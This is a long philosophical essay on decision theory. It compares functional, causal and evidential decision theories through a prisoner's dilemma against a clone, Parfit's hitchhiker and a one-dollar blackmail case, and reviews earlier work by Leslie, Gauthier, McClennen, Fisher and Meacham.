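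A functional decision theorist can instead accept the jump and explain it. On this reply, the choice depends on whether the agent can affect the forecast by settling how she decides. She can't if the predictor looks only at her passport, and she usually can't if the predictor is a shrewd acquaintance who goes by gut feeling, so in those cases she takes both boxes. She can if the predictor simulates her, so then she takes only one. If she could tell whether she was in the simulation, she should take one box there and both in reality, and collect $1,001,000. The theory's verdict can therefore change more than once as the predictor and the agent improve, and each change corresponds to a change in what she can get.

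Causal decision theory has a jump of the same size in its recommendations. If a machine reads the agent's brain a tenth of a second *before* she decides and fills box B accordingly, with 99% accuracy, a CDT agent takes both boxes. If the machine reads her brain a tenth of a second *after* she decides, with the same accuracy, her decision causes the contents of the box, and she takes only box B. Causal decision theorists will say that this jump comes in the right place, because only the second machine responds to anything she does. Functional decision theorists say the same about the line between a blind process and a model. They can defend that claim only if there is a fact about which processes are models of her decision function, and MacAskill denies that there is one.

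## What the agent is in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy

If any two separate processes share a decision function, an agent and her exact copy surely do. In an example from Schwarz's report on the FDT paper, the police arrest a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both confess, each gets five years. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other.

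| Twinky's sentence | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 0 years | 5 years |

This case has no predictor, so nobody can object that one is rewarding irrational people. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's way of deciding causally influences the forecast, but here nothing in Twinky affects her clone once the cloning is over. If she could have committed to silence before the cloning, her clone would have inherited the commitment, so even a CDT agent would have made it. But suppose she first thinks about the question in her cell.

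A CDT agent confesses. If the clone stays silent, confessing saves Twinky one year, and if the clone confesses, it saves her five. If her credence that the clone stays silent is p, she expects to serve 10 − 9p years by staying silent and 5 − 5p by confessing. Staying silent therefore adds 5 − 4p years, which is at least one year whatever she believes about the clone. The clone reasons the same way, so they each serve five years.

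An EDT agent's choice depends on how likely the two prisoners are to make the same choice. Suppose that probability is m, whichever choice Twinky makes. She then expects m × 1 + (1 − m) × 10 = 10 − 9m years if she stays silent and m × 5 + (1 − m) × 0 = 5m years if she confesses. Silence is better when m is greater than 10/14, or about 71%. The probability is well above that for an exact copy, but it may not be for a stranger, even if strangers usually act alike. If everyone confesses nine times in ten, independently of everyone else, two prisoners make the same choice 82% of the time. But Twinky's silence would be no evidence that the other prisoner is silent, so she would expect 9.1 years from silence and 4.5 from confessing.

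An FDT agent considers each possible output of her decision function. Her clone runs the same function on the same input, so if the output is silence, both stay silent and she serves one year. If it is confession, both confess and she serves five. So she stays silent. She ignores the sentences of zero and ten years because an exact copy never chooses differently.

### Ensuring what a copy does

The argument for silence is older than LessWrong. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a version of it under the name "superrationality". He argued that rational players who face the same problem, and know this about each other, will reach the same answer. Each can therefore rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently, compare the two that are left, and stay silent. Hofstadter's players don't have to be copies, because he assumes that there is one rational answer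 and that all of them will find it. But a causal decision theorist can agree that there is one rational answer and say that it is to confess, in which case both players confess and get five years each. To reach silence, Hofstadter also needs the premise that a player may treat the choice between the two matching outcomes as hers to make.

In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for that premise. His agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The agent and its copy are far apart and see exactly the same simulated room, with a whiteboard and markers. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each chooses before any signal from the other could arrive. If the agent wants certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offers it ten million dollars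 to make the two boards differ, it will fail, however whimsically it behaves. Carlsmith concludes that the agent controls what the copy writes and which option the copy chooses. He thinks defecting would be "totally crazy", because the agent can get a million dollars by cooperating and only a thousand by defecting.

Carlsmith also objects to the numbers in the CDT calculation. An agent that is 99% sure its copy will defect values cooperating at $10,000 (a 1% chance of the million) and defecting at $11,000. But if it cooperated it would get a million, so $10,000 is not what it should expect from cooperating. Causal decision theorists, however, use the figure to measure how well the act would do given what the agent now believes about the copy, not to forecast the result. They accept that this can differ from what the agent would expect if it learned that it had cooperated. Carlsmith's objection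 will therefore persuade only people who already think that an expected utility should be a forecast.

Carlsmith's use of the word "control" depends on a view about free will. Suppose the authorities make the copy on Monday and both systems choose on Friday. By Monday, the agent's state and code already determine what it will do. Compatibilists hold that it can still choose freely. Carlsmith agrees, and adds that if the agent is free to decide on Friday, and only one decision is compatible with Monday's state, then in the sense that matters in practice it also decides what Monday's state was going to lead to. He denies that it *changes* anything about Monday. Other compatibilists can reply that an act is free because it comes from the agent's own reasons, and that this gives the agent no control over where those reasons came from, or over a copy with reasons of its own.

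Thirty years earlier, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) had named this kind of control "quasi-causation" in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*. He imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he pushes against it he feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and his double is standing on the other side. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double does the same. Leslie can therefore *ensure* the second bird's death without *causing* it, since his hand never touches the second stone. He argues that this is as good as causation for getting things done. Unlike causation, it works in both directions, so the double also ensures Leslie's throw.

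Leslie uses the idea to explain what is wrong with the argument for confessing. His prisoner sits opposite a computer replica of himself. He gets a million minutes of freedom if neither confesses and a thousand if both do, and confessing always adds a thousand. Leslie then replaces the replica with an actor who tries to press whichever button the prisoner presses. The prisoner's choice now causes the actor's, so he clearly should not confess. Yet a four-cell table still makes confessing look better in each column. Leslie says the table is misleading because it treats the two choices as unconnected, and that the same is true in the replica case.

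A causal decision theorist will reply that the dominance argument was meant only for cases in which one's act does not cause the other's, so it covers the replica but not the actor. Leslie was answering a 1979 paper on the dilemma by David Lewis. Lewis thought it rational to confess "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", since each will be betrayed or not regardless of whether he betrays the other.

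### Identity, control and concern

The claim that an agent "is her algorithm" can mean three things. It can mean that she *is* the function, and the two bodies are places where it runs. It can mean that by choosing she *controls* what the function outputs wherever it runs. Or it can mean that she *cares* about everyone who runs it.

Leslie's example shows that someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. When he sees a snake creeping up on his double, he fears the snake that must be creeping up on him, not the one he sees. He also insists that he does not throw two stones. So he claims control over his double, but denies that he is his double and shows no concern for him.

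Caring about the clone would be enough to justify silence, even under CDT. Schwarz points out that Twinky could care about her clone's sentence as much as her own. She would then want the shortest combined sentence, which is two years if both stay silent and ten years in every other case. Silence is better if the clone stays silent and equally good if the clone confesses, so Schwarz is slightly too strong in calling it the dominant option. A CDT agent with these preferences stays silent if she thinks there is any chance that the clone will.

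Partial concern for the clone helps less. Suppose she gives the clone's years in prison half the weight of her own. If the clone stays silent, the weighted total is 1.5 years if she stays silent and 5 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years if she stays silent and 7.5 if she confesses. A CDT agent then stays silent only if she is more than about 42% confident that the clone will stay silent.

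Schwarz uses concern to explain how CDT agents could come to cooperate. But it changes the example, in which neither prisoner cares about the other, and the usual case for silence doesn't rely on it. Carlsmith's agent is selfish, and can even know which of the two it is from the colour of its hat, so it is not cooperating out of doubt about whether it is the copy. He adds a version in which the authorities alter the copy's values, so that the original wants to create flourishing utopias and the copy wants to create paperclips. If their choices are still correlated closely enough, he thinks that each should cooperate. (UDT has trouble with selfish twins, because it ranks whole histories of the world and has no marker for which person is "me", as a commenter on MacAskill's essay notes.)

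The claim that Twinky is the function fits the story badly. If she is, both prison sentences are hers, and it makes no sense to say that she cares about only one of them. She would stay silent to serve two years in total instead of ten, which is how someone who cares about both prisoners would reason. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky represents the decision-maker as a computational process and arrives at cooperation in the one-shot dilemma. But this representation can be just a way to work out what follows from her choice, and using it doesn't require believing that she is the process.

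The claim is still attractive because it removes a puzzle about control. If Twinky controls her clone, the clone also controls her, and it is hard to say who is in charge. Carlsmith first says that each is the other's puppet, then that neither is a puppet. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, suggests thinking of the agent as the algorithm acting through its instances, rather than as one instance that controls the others. His reason is that an agent's policy also helps determine which instances exist.

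But Twinky can believe that she is one body and still accept that she has control in Leslie's sense. She needs to believe that if she stays silent, her clone will too, because of what they have in common and not by luck. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay observes that causation runs one way, whereas conditionals like this one can be true in both directions at once. "Control" means less here than it usually does, since neither twin has any power that the other lacks. The case for silence depends on this weaker control and the claim that it should guide her choice, not on identity or concern.

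An EDT agent stays silent because her silence is evidence that her clone will too, so she doesn't even need control over the clone's choice. The difference between evidence and control matters when the same genes cause both smoking and a disease. Leslie says that a smoker's choice may help to ensure that her identical twin smokes, but not that her twin has the genes or gets the disease. An EDT agent who didn't know her own motives would treat her choice to smoke as bad news about all three.

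However, Leslie may not be entitled to stop where he does. He explained "ensuring" by the conditional "if I did it, he would". If the genes strictly determine who smokes, then "if I smoked, my twin would have the genes" seems true in much the same sense. He has to say that a choice settles the output of whatever the twins share, but not how they came to share it. Functional decision theorists say exactly this, but their view then requires a fact about what two agents share.

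### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

MacAskill denies that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means "negative" in that country too, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reports its negative, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill says that which description is right depends only on our interpretation. If so, whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on interpretation, and so does what an FDT agent should do.

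One commenter replied that it is enough that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate one's behaviour into the other's. If a simulation of the agent works in French, she can ask what happens if she outputs "two boxes" and the simulation outputs "deux boîtes".

The reply works for prisoners too. Suppose that the other prisoner is a machine that ticks the right-hand box on its police form whenever Twinky ticks the left-hand box on hers, and vice versa. We could say that it runs her algorithm in a different notation or that it runs the opposite algorithm. Her choice depends only on how the police will read the forms, not on which description we prefer. If "silent" is on the left of her form and on the right of the machine's, their answers will match and she should stay silent. If the forms are identical, the machine will do the opposite of what she does, so she should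 confess and go free.

MacAskill also worries that there may be too many matches. If we can pair up the states of two systems however we like, some process in the US economy may match the agent's algorithm. An FDT agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice. Philosophers of mind already knew this problem. As Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. On such a view, a rock would be a copy of Twinky. The mathematics of computation does not settle the issue, because it concerns abstract algorithms. How these relate to physical systems needs a separate investigation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation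 in Physical Systems* explains.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam was wrong to match an automaton only to the states that a rock happens to pass through. Chalmers requires the system's causal structure to mirror the automaton's structure, which means that the system *would* also have made the right transitions from other states. If the police had offered Twinky a different deal, her clone would have responded to it as she would have, but the rock would not have changed in any corresponding way, and almost certainly neither would the economy.

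Even on Chalmers's account, one physical system can implement several automata at once, and Shagrir examines whether other accounts avoid this. It doesn't matter to Twinky if the clone also runs other algorithms, as long as it runs hers and the output of hers determines whether it confesses. Demski adds that people who think of minds as computations already need facts about which computations are running, for example to say which organisms are suffering. This gives them a reason to expect a solution, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects that view of the mind.

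Stuart Armstrong, a defender of FDT, proposed in 2026 to stop asking whether two algorithms are the same. His agent first works out what she should do under CDT, then looks for correspondences between her decision process and other processes in the world. Two functions f and g correspond if there are reversible relabellings, a for inputs and b for outputs, such that g(a(x)) = b(f(x)) for every relevant input x. For the two calculators, a leaves the input unchanged and b flips the sign of the output. A correspondence can be partial, covering only the choice between two buttons.

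The agent relies on a correspondence only if she can check it by ordinary means, such as reading the code or feeding both processes many inputs to try to make them diverge. She must also expect to do better by using it than by following CDT. Suppose Twinky has confidence r that her clone's choice corresponds to hers, and thinks that otherwise the clone will confess whatever she does. Her expected sentence is then r × 1 + (1 − r) × 10 = 10 − 9r years if she stays silent and 5 years if she confesses, so she stays silent if r is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. Shared genes are not enough to rely on, because new reasons may change her choice while her genes stay the same.

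Under this proposal, two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one has found a correspondence that the other missed. Causal decision theorists cannot consistently object to that, since what a CDT agent should do also depends on her beliefs about causes. A better objection is that the tests show only that two processes give matching outputs, so Armstrong still has to assume that an agent should choose as though she were setting both outputs.

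### Brothers and other near-copies

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published in June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT gives no advice about a near-copy, such as the agent's brother, an almost exact duplicate, or the next version of the same AI model. A near-copy runs a different mathematical function from the agent's. An FDT agent has to ask what the near-copy's function would output if her own function gave an output that it cannot give, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks that this question has no answer. FDT would then also give no advice about Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

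She could instead ask how likely her brother is to stay silent given that she does. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into a version of EDT. She would also take one box when the predictor reads her genes, which FDT agents are not supposed to do. Considering only correlations with other *algorithms* doesn't help. He imagines an algorithm that checks whether people have a lesion and, if they do, harms their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Her choice to smoke is then evidence about what this algorithm did, so she would abstain.

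Demski's comments on MacAskill's essay partly support this criticism. He thinks logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, is real progress. But he says it has so far produced only a conditional that is closer in spirit to EDT's.

Functional decision theorists have a better answer for some near-copies. The brother only has to share the part of the agent's mind that settles whether to confess. If both of them reduce the problem to the same table of prison sentences and apply the same rule to it, then that rule is the same function in both heads, even if their memories and tastes differ. She may not know whether he will reason in this way, but this is ordinary uncertainty, which r can represent. The algorithm that checks for lesions isn't a problem either, because no part of it works out whether to smoke. But if her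 brother confesses because the police frighten him, the two of them may not share any function exactly. A functional decision theorist must then either treat his choice as independent of hers or explain how two functions can be *partly* the same, which nobody has yet done.

Carlsmith and Leslie avoid this problem by letting the connection come in degrees. Leslie would still refuse to confess if his replica matched him only 92% of the time. With his payoffs, a match rate just over 50% is enough, because a million minutes is so much more than a thousand. Twinky needs a more reliable match. Against a 92% copy she expects 1.72 years in prison from silence and 4.6 from confessing, but against a 65% copy she expects 4.15 from silence and 3.25 from confessing.

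Carlsmith admits that his whiteboard example is most persuasive when the copy would match the agent's every whim. Two near-copies playing only for toy money might soon behave differently. Even a light signalling to one of them that the other has already chosen could weaken the correlation, since some people would defect only when they saw the light. He thinks the relevant measure is how closely their choices match when the real money is at stake.

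Leslie applies his idea to elections. He suggests that someone who gets out of bed to vote may ensure that hundreds of similar people in her party vote too, though he concedes that some similar people in the other party will also vote. He offers no evidence about the size of this effect. It could easily be small, since a person who already knows her voting habits learns little about other people by acting on those habits once more.

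Bentham's Bulldog also presents a paradox. Someone who was psychologically identical to the agent until the moment of choice defects. If they run the same algorithm, she should cooperate. But then she would choose differently from him, so they must run different algorithms, and she should defect. Now they choose alike again, so they run the same algorithm after all. (She doesn't know what he did, and the question is what she has most reason to do given the facts.)

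The paradox depends on letting her choice determine which algorithm she was running. We can avoid it by having the psychology they shared beforehand determine the algorithm instead. If that psychology is deterministic and they receive the same inputs, she will defect, as he did, and the functional decision theorist will say that both would have done better if their shared function had output cooperation. If chance plays a part, they may choose differently, and she has to estimate how closely their choices are connected.

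### What causal decision theorists still reject

Causal and functional decision theorists can agree on all the physical facts about Twinky and her clone. The two prisoners have the same psychology, no signal passes between them, and they will choose alike. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. In a 2020 exchange with a reader of his blog, Schwarz says that Twinky should confess, even though he accepts that those who stay silent do better and that, by hypothesis, they make the same choice as their twins.

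The two sides also agree on several comparisons. If the clone's choice is held fixed, confessing saves Twinky one year or five. A designer who had to choose a program before making two copies of it would do better with the silent program, and a CDT agent in that position would choose it because the choice would cause both copies to stay silent. MacAskill suggests that defecting is the right act even though one should be the sort of person who cooperates. But the advantages he mentions for cooperative people are causal, and they arise in situations such as repeated dilemmas or dealings with others who can tell what they are like. Twinky gets none of these advantages in a single dilemma with a clone that already exists.

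By the test set out at the start, we should therefore ask both sides to assess her choice in the cell, given everything she knows there. They still give opposite answers. Schwarz agrees that the right question is what Twinky should do. Carlsmith says he is not merely recommending a good type of person to be or a promise to make in advance, and that his argument applies equally well before and after the copying. He suspects the debate about what is "rational" in Newcomb's problem is partly about words, but he finds this harder to believe of the perfect twins. Distinguishing her act from the output of her function doesn't help much either. The two can differ in the blackmail case, but here an FDT agent supposes both that the output is silence and that she stays silent.

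The two sides disagree about whether Twinky may hold the clone's choice fixed while comparing her options. A causal decision theorist can point out that if someone reached into her cell and forced her hand, the clone's hand wouldn't move, so her act has no effect on the clone. A functional decision theorist can answer that Twinky cannot perform this experiment on herself, because if her clone receives exactly the same inputs, any coin she tosses to make her choice will land the same way in the other cell. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might learn more easily that it directly controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers.

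The two sides would therefore disagree about whether confessing helped Twinky after both prisoners have confessed. The causal decision theorist would say that it saved her five years, because her clone confessed and she would have served ten if she had stayed silent. The functional decision theorist would say that she was never in danger of serving ten, and that confessing added four years to her sentence.

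## Acts and dispositions in Parfit's hitchhiker and blackmail

Twinky has to choose without knowing what her clone has done, but in Parfit's hitchhiker and in blackmail, the agent chooses after seeing what the other party did.

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will go to a cash machine there and pay him $1,000. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she will. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Derek Parfit invented the case, and these figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares. Once she is standing at the cash machine, should she pay?

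A CDT agent keeps the money, because the driver has already taken her to town. An EDT agent keeps it too. She knows she has survived, so learning that she had paid would only tell her that she was $1,000 poorer. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a LessWrong page on the case, points out that the traveller already knows while she is talking to the driver whether she will pay in town. If she follows CDT or EDT, her promise to pay is a lie, and he will probably notice and drive off.

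An FDT agent pays. She compares the outputs her decision function could give for the input "I have arrived in the city". If the output is "pay", the driver takes her 99% of the time, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If the output is "don't pay", he leaves her behind 99% of the time, and her expected loss is $990,000. She makes this comparison at the cash machine, already knowing that she is alive, but she still counts the chance of dying in the desert because she uses what she sees only to identify which output she is choosing.

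As in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the verdict doesn't depend on FDT's impossible suppositions, and an agent who follows updateless CDT also pays. The dispute is about whether she should still take the desert into account after she has left it.

### A blackmailer who asks for a dollar

In an example from Schwarz, the agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He approaches only people he expects to pay, and his predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible. She is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else.

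CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer the dollar. Schwarz takes FDT to require refusal, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He asks how that could matter to someone who is already being blackmailed, since not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

When the demand is this small, whether an FDT agent pays depends on how reliably the blackmailer avoids people who would refuse. Suppose ruin is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction e of those who would refuse. She expects to lose $1 if her function's output is "pay" and e × $1,000,000 if it is "refuse", so she refuses only if e is below one in a million. If he wrongly approaches one refuser in ten thousand, she pays the dollar, as Schwarz recommends.

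Yudkowsky and Soares make the same calculation for a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage. If he wrongly approaches 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. She pays once the error rate passes 0.1%. (They give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, which looks like a slip for 0.11%.) Schwarz's objection therefore works only if the blackmailer is almost never wrong. Schwarz can stipulate this, however, and an FDT agent will then accept ruin rather than pay a dollar.

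One commenter on Schwarz's report replies that the case is impossible, since the blackmailer would never have approached someone who was going to refuse. The case is impossible only if the blackmailer is infallible, and Schwarz answers that he meant one who sometimes makes mistakes. A LessWrong user called dxu suggests instead that the person reading the letter may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, and probably is if she refuses. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. As in Newcomb's problem, she has reason to doubt that she is real if the blackmailer runs detailed simulations, but not if he is just a good judge of character.

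Both sides agree that it is better to have been disposed to pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, and CDT and EDT agents would gladly bind themselves in advance to do both. Schwarz accepts that known FDT agents are less likely to face blackmail, but he thinks other people can get the same protection. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers will leave him alone. A CDT agent who cares enough about keeping promises will pay the driver.

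These agents want different things from the agents in the original cases, so they don't show what a purely selfish person should do, but they may explain some of our intuitions. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people who would pay the driver often say they would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent and they can see the million. Yet the payoffs have the same structure, since in each case someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to people who will then give up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the moral overtones of cheating a rescuer may influence the first answer. A reader can check this by imagining that the driver will burn the money and doesn't care whether he gets it. If paying now seems pointless, gratitude or fairness probably made it seem rational before.

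### Assessing acts and dispositions separately

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill offers a way to accept the agreed facts about dispositions without accepting that the agent should pay the driver. He distinguishes between assessing something directly, by its own consequences, and assessing it indirectly, by whether it conforms to something else that has good consequences. For example, Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism assesses sets of rules directly and acts indirectly, so the right act is the one that follows the best rules, even if breaking them would do more good on this occasion. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly do something similar, identifying the best decision procedure and judging acts by whether they conform to it.

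MacAskill prefers to assess everything directly. On his "global" version of CDT, the right act is the one with the highest causal expected utility, and the same test applies to characters, motives, rules and anything else one can evaluate. The right act at the cash machine is to keep the money, and the right sort of person to be is someone who pays. These judgments don't contradict each other, because one assesses an act and the other a character. MacAskill therefore dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality". In his view, paying is irrational, but it results from a disposition that it is rational to have.

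If FDT were only a theory of dispositions, the two sides would be answering different questions. Some people on the LessWrong side do describe their view this way. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, quotes a user who once thought Newcomb's problem showed that irrationality can be rewarded. He changed his mind after deciding that he should have asked which decision theory leads to the greatest payoff, instead of which decision gives the best payoff at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer to "reserve the word 'rational'" for procedures that our best theory endorses. A causal decision theorist could accept that usage and still ask what to do at the cash machine.

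However, Yudkowsky and Soares also give advice about what to do at the cash machine. They write that an FDT agent can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly", and that she should leave the thousand dollars behind even when she can see that the other box is full. Even if we assess only her present act, given everything she now knows, they say she should pay and MacAskill says she should not. A theory that assessed only dispositions would not imply either answer.

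Global CDT also separates acts from dispositions less than it appears to. Being a payer was the best disposition to have while the driver was judging her. Once she is in the city, if nobody will ever judge her this way again, that disposition loses her $1,000 and gains her nothing. A global causal decision theorist should then say that the best disposition *from now on* is the non-payer's. If we assess her act and her disposition at the same moment, we therefore reach the same verdict on both. As in the prisoner's dilemma, MacAskill can avoid this result only by supposing that she will have further dealings, which Schwarz rules out by stipulating that the situation will never recur.

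The important disagreement is about whether someone who has left the desert should still choose from the standpoint she had there. Both sides agree that paying was the best policy from that standpoint.

### Can she act against the best disposition?

A functional decision theorist can ask why an agent who knows which disposition is best would ever depart from it. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid quotes Heighn, a defender of FDT, who says that "What type of agent do I want to be?" and "What decision should I make?" are the same question, because the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it. A comment on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the same point about a predictor that has read the agent's source code.

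The fact that nobody acts against her complete set of dispositions doesn't show that the traveller has a reason to pay. If she keeps the money, she was a non-payer all along and the driver misjudged her, as he does one non-payer in a hundred. A causal decision theorist will say that she was lucky and has no reason to wish she were one of the others. If the driver is infallible, everyone who reaches the city will pay, but we can still ask whether they have a good reason to, just as we can ask whether someone who is going to wash her hands for the tenth time has a good reason to do so.

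omnizoid uses a gruesome example to separate the two questions. A predictor creates only people who, he predicts, will cut off their own legs once they exist. Life without legs is better than no life, but life with legs is better still. Heighn accepts that such a person should cut off her legs. omnizoid answers that once she exists, there is no chance that she will turn out not to exist, whatever she does. The example has the same structure as the hitchhiker, with existence replacing rescue and legs replacing the fare. Anyone who would pay the driver but keep her legs must therefore point to a difference, such as the traveller's promise.

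Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument. Everyone accepts that if the traveller can sign an enforceable contract to pay, she should. The contract helps only because it makes her payment predictable. If she would predictably pay without one, she gets the same rescue and saves the lawyer's fee. They conclude that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is also rational to act as though one were bound.

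Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of "binding", and the distinction shows where this argument can be challenged. Binding can be an extra option, like signing the contract, that leads directly to the outcome of the whole plan. A CDT agent in the desert would take that option. Binding can also be willpower, the ability to make a plan and then invariably carry it out. Meacham points out that willpower doesn't help someone who always does as CDT requires, because she can't carry out a plan to pay without violating CDT.

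Acting *as though* one were bound is a kind of binding that relies on willpower, so the traveller still needs a reason to use her willpower at the cash machine. She wouldn't need one if her earlier self had removed the choice, but then she wouldn't be deciding at all, as Schwarz says of agents who bind themselves to one-boxing. The reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that the driver's judgement depended on what the traveller would decide at the cash machine. A causal decision theorist agrees, but replies that the judgement is now in the past. They again disagree about whether the prospect of being left in the desert should still count once she has been rescued.

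### The argument before LessWrong

Academic philosophers had been arguing about these cases for a quarter of a century before LessWrong existed, and several reached conclusions close to FDT's.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit tells the hitchhiker story about himself. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he knows will be worse for him, so the driver leaves him in the desert. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. In his other example, an armed robber invades a man's house, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that the robber's threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does while drugged is not. Parfit assesses acts and dispositions separately, and MacAskill's global CDT is close to his view, apart from the label.

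David Gauthier denied that they could be separated in this way. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for herself at each moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she gains from the arrangement as a whole. If others can tell the two apart fairly well, constrained maximisers receive offers that straightforward maximisers never get. Gauthier infers that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, and then that acts expressing a rational disposition are rational too. His traveller pays the driver, and is rationally required to do so. Gauthier therefore assesses acts indirectly, which is very close to what MacAskill takes Yudkowsky and Soares to be doing. However, he judges dispositions by their ordinary causal effects and does not need subjunctive dependence.

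Parfit objected that a good disposition can lead to a disastrous act. Suppose someone has made himself ignore all threats, so that nobody will bother to threaten him. Then someone threatens him by mistake and really will carry out the threat. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to ignore it. In the discussion of *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, one commenter suggests that an even better disposition would be to ignore all threats except those that obviously result from an accident. This works for accidental threats, such as one caused by a moment of confusion, but not against Schwarz's blackmailer. If the agent makes an exception for blackmailers who have misjudged her, she will pay anyone who approaches her. A good predictor will foresee this, so he will not have misjudged her when he approaches.

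Gauthier later changed his test. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he says that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent can expect to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. The traveller's plan to pay passes, because it leaves her $1,000 poorer but alive, and without it she would probably be dead. A plan to refuse blackmail fails if the letter arrives anyway, because refusing will ruin the victim, and without the plan she would have lost only a dollar. By this test, an agent should therefore pay both the driver and the blackmailer, which is probably what most people would say.

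The revised test shows a difference between the two cases. The traveller at the cash machine has already benefited from her disposition to pay, but the woman with the letter has gained nothing from her disposition to refuse, which would have benefited her only if the blackmailer had stayed away. An FDT agent gives both benefits the same kind of weight.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) assesses plans. His "resolute" chooser adopts the plan she judges best at the outset, then follows it because she adopted it, even when a fresh look would favour doing something else. She pays the driver if she resolved to in the desert. Resolute choice differs from FDT in requiring that she actually made the plan. The person whom omnizoid's predictor creates never had a chance to plan, so resolute choice gives her no reason to cut off her legs.

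Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to repair problems in Gauthier's early version. Fisher assesses an act by the disposition it expresses and compares his theory with CDT. He thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either theory, but he favours his own because it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. His argument treats the choice of theory partly as a choice about what the word "rational" is for, as with the car-of-the-year prize. Fisher counts the causal effects of a disposition from a "critical point" in time, so his verdicts depend on where that point lies. If a predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her disposition didn't cause the forecast, whereas FDT requires only that the predictor modelled her decision function. Schwarz complained that the draft of the FDT paper he refereed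 mentioned neither Fisher's theory nor *Morals by Agreement*, although both closely resemble FDT and respond to cases like these.

Meacham's theory comes closest to FDT. He considers comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Under his rule, cohesive expected utility maximisation, the agent should perform the act that belongs to the best such strategy, judged by her initial credences. This is nearly the definition of UDT. The rule has a causal and an evidential version, and neither uses algorithms or impossible suppositions. Both versions can therefore differ from FDT when the connection between two agents is neither causal nor evidential in the required way, but they recommend the same acts as FDT in the hitchhiker and blackmail cases.

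He developed the rule in response to a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They had said that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this is no fault in the agents. Meacham turns their remark into the general principle that if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. By that principle, a CDT agent's death in the desert is no objection to CDT. Meacham argues that we should reject the principle. One reason to agree with him is that a theory of choice is supposed to guide people in the situation they are in, and stranded hitchhikers rarely have a way to make a binding promise.

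The table lists each view's verdict on a selfish agent, assuming the blackmailer makes mistakes rarely enough for the refusal policy to be worthwhile.

| View | What has to be best | Pays the driver? | Pays a blackmailer who has misjudged her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, EDT, Parfit, global CDT | Her act, given what she knows now | No | Yes |
| Gauthier in 1986 | Her disposition | Yes | No |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Her plan, if she is better off than she would have been without it | Yes | Yes |
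| McClennen | The plan she adopted | If she planned to | Not if she planned to refuse |
| Fisher | Her disposition, from the critical point on | Yes | No, if that point is early enough |
| Meacham | Her strategy, by her initial credences | Yes | No |
| FDT | The output of her decision function | Yes | No |

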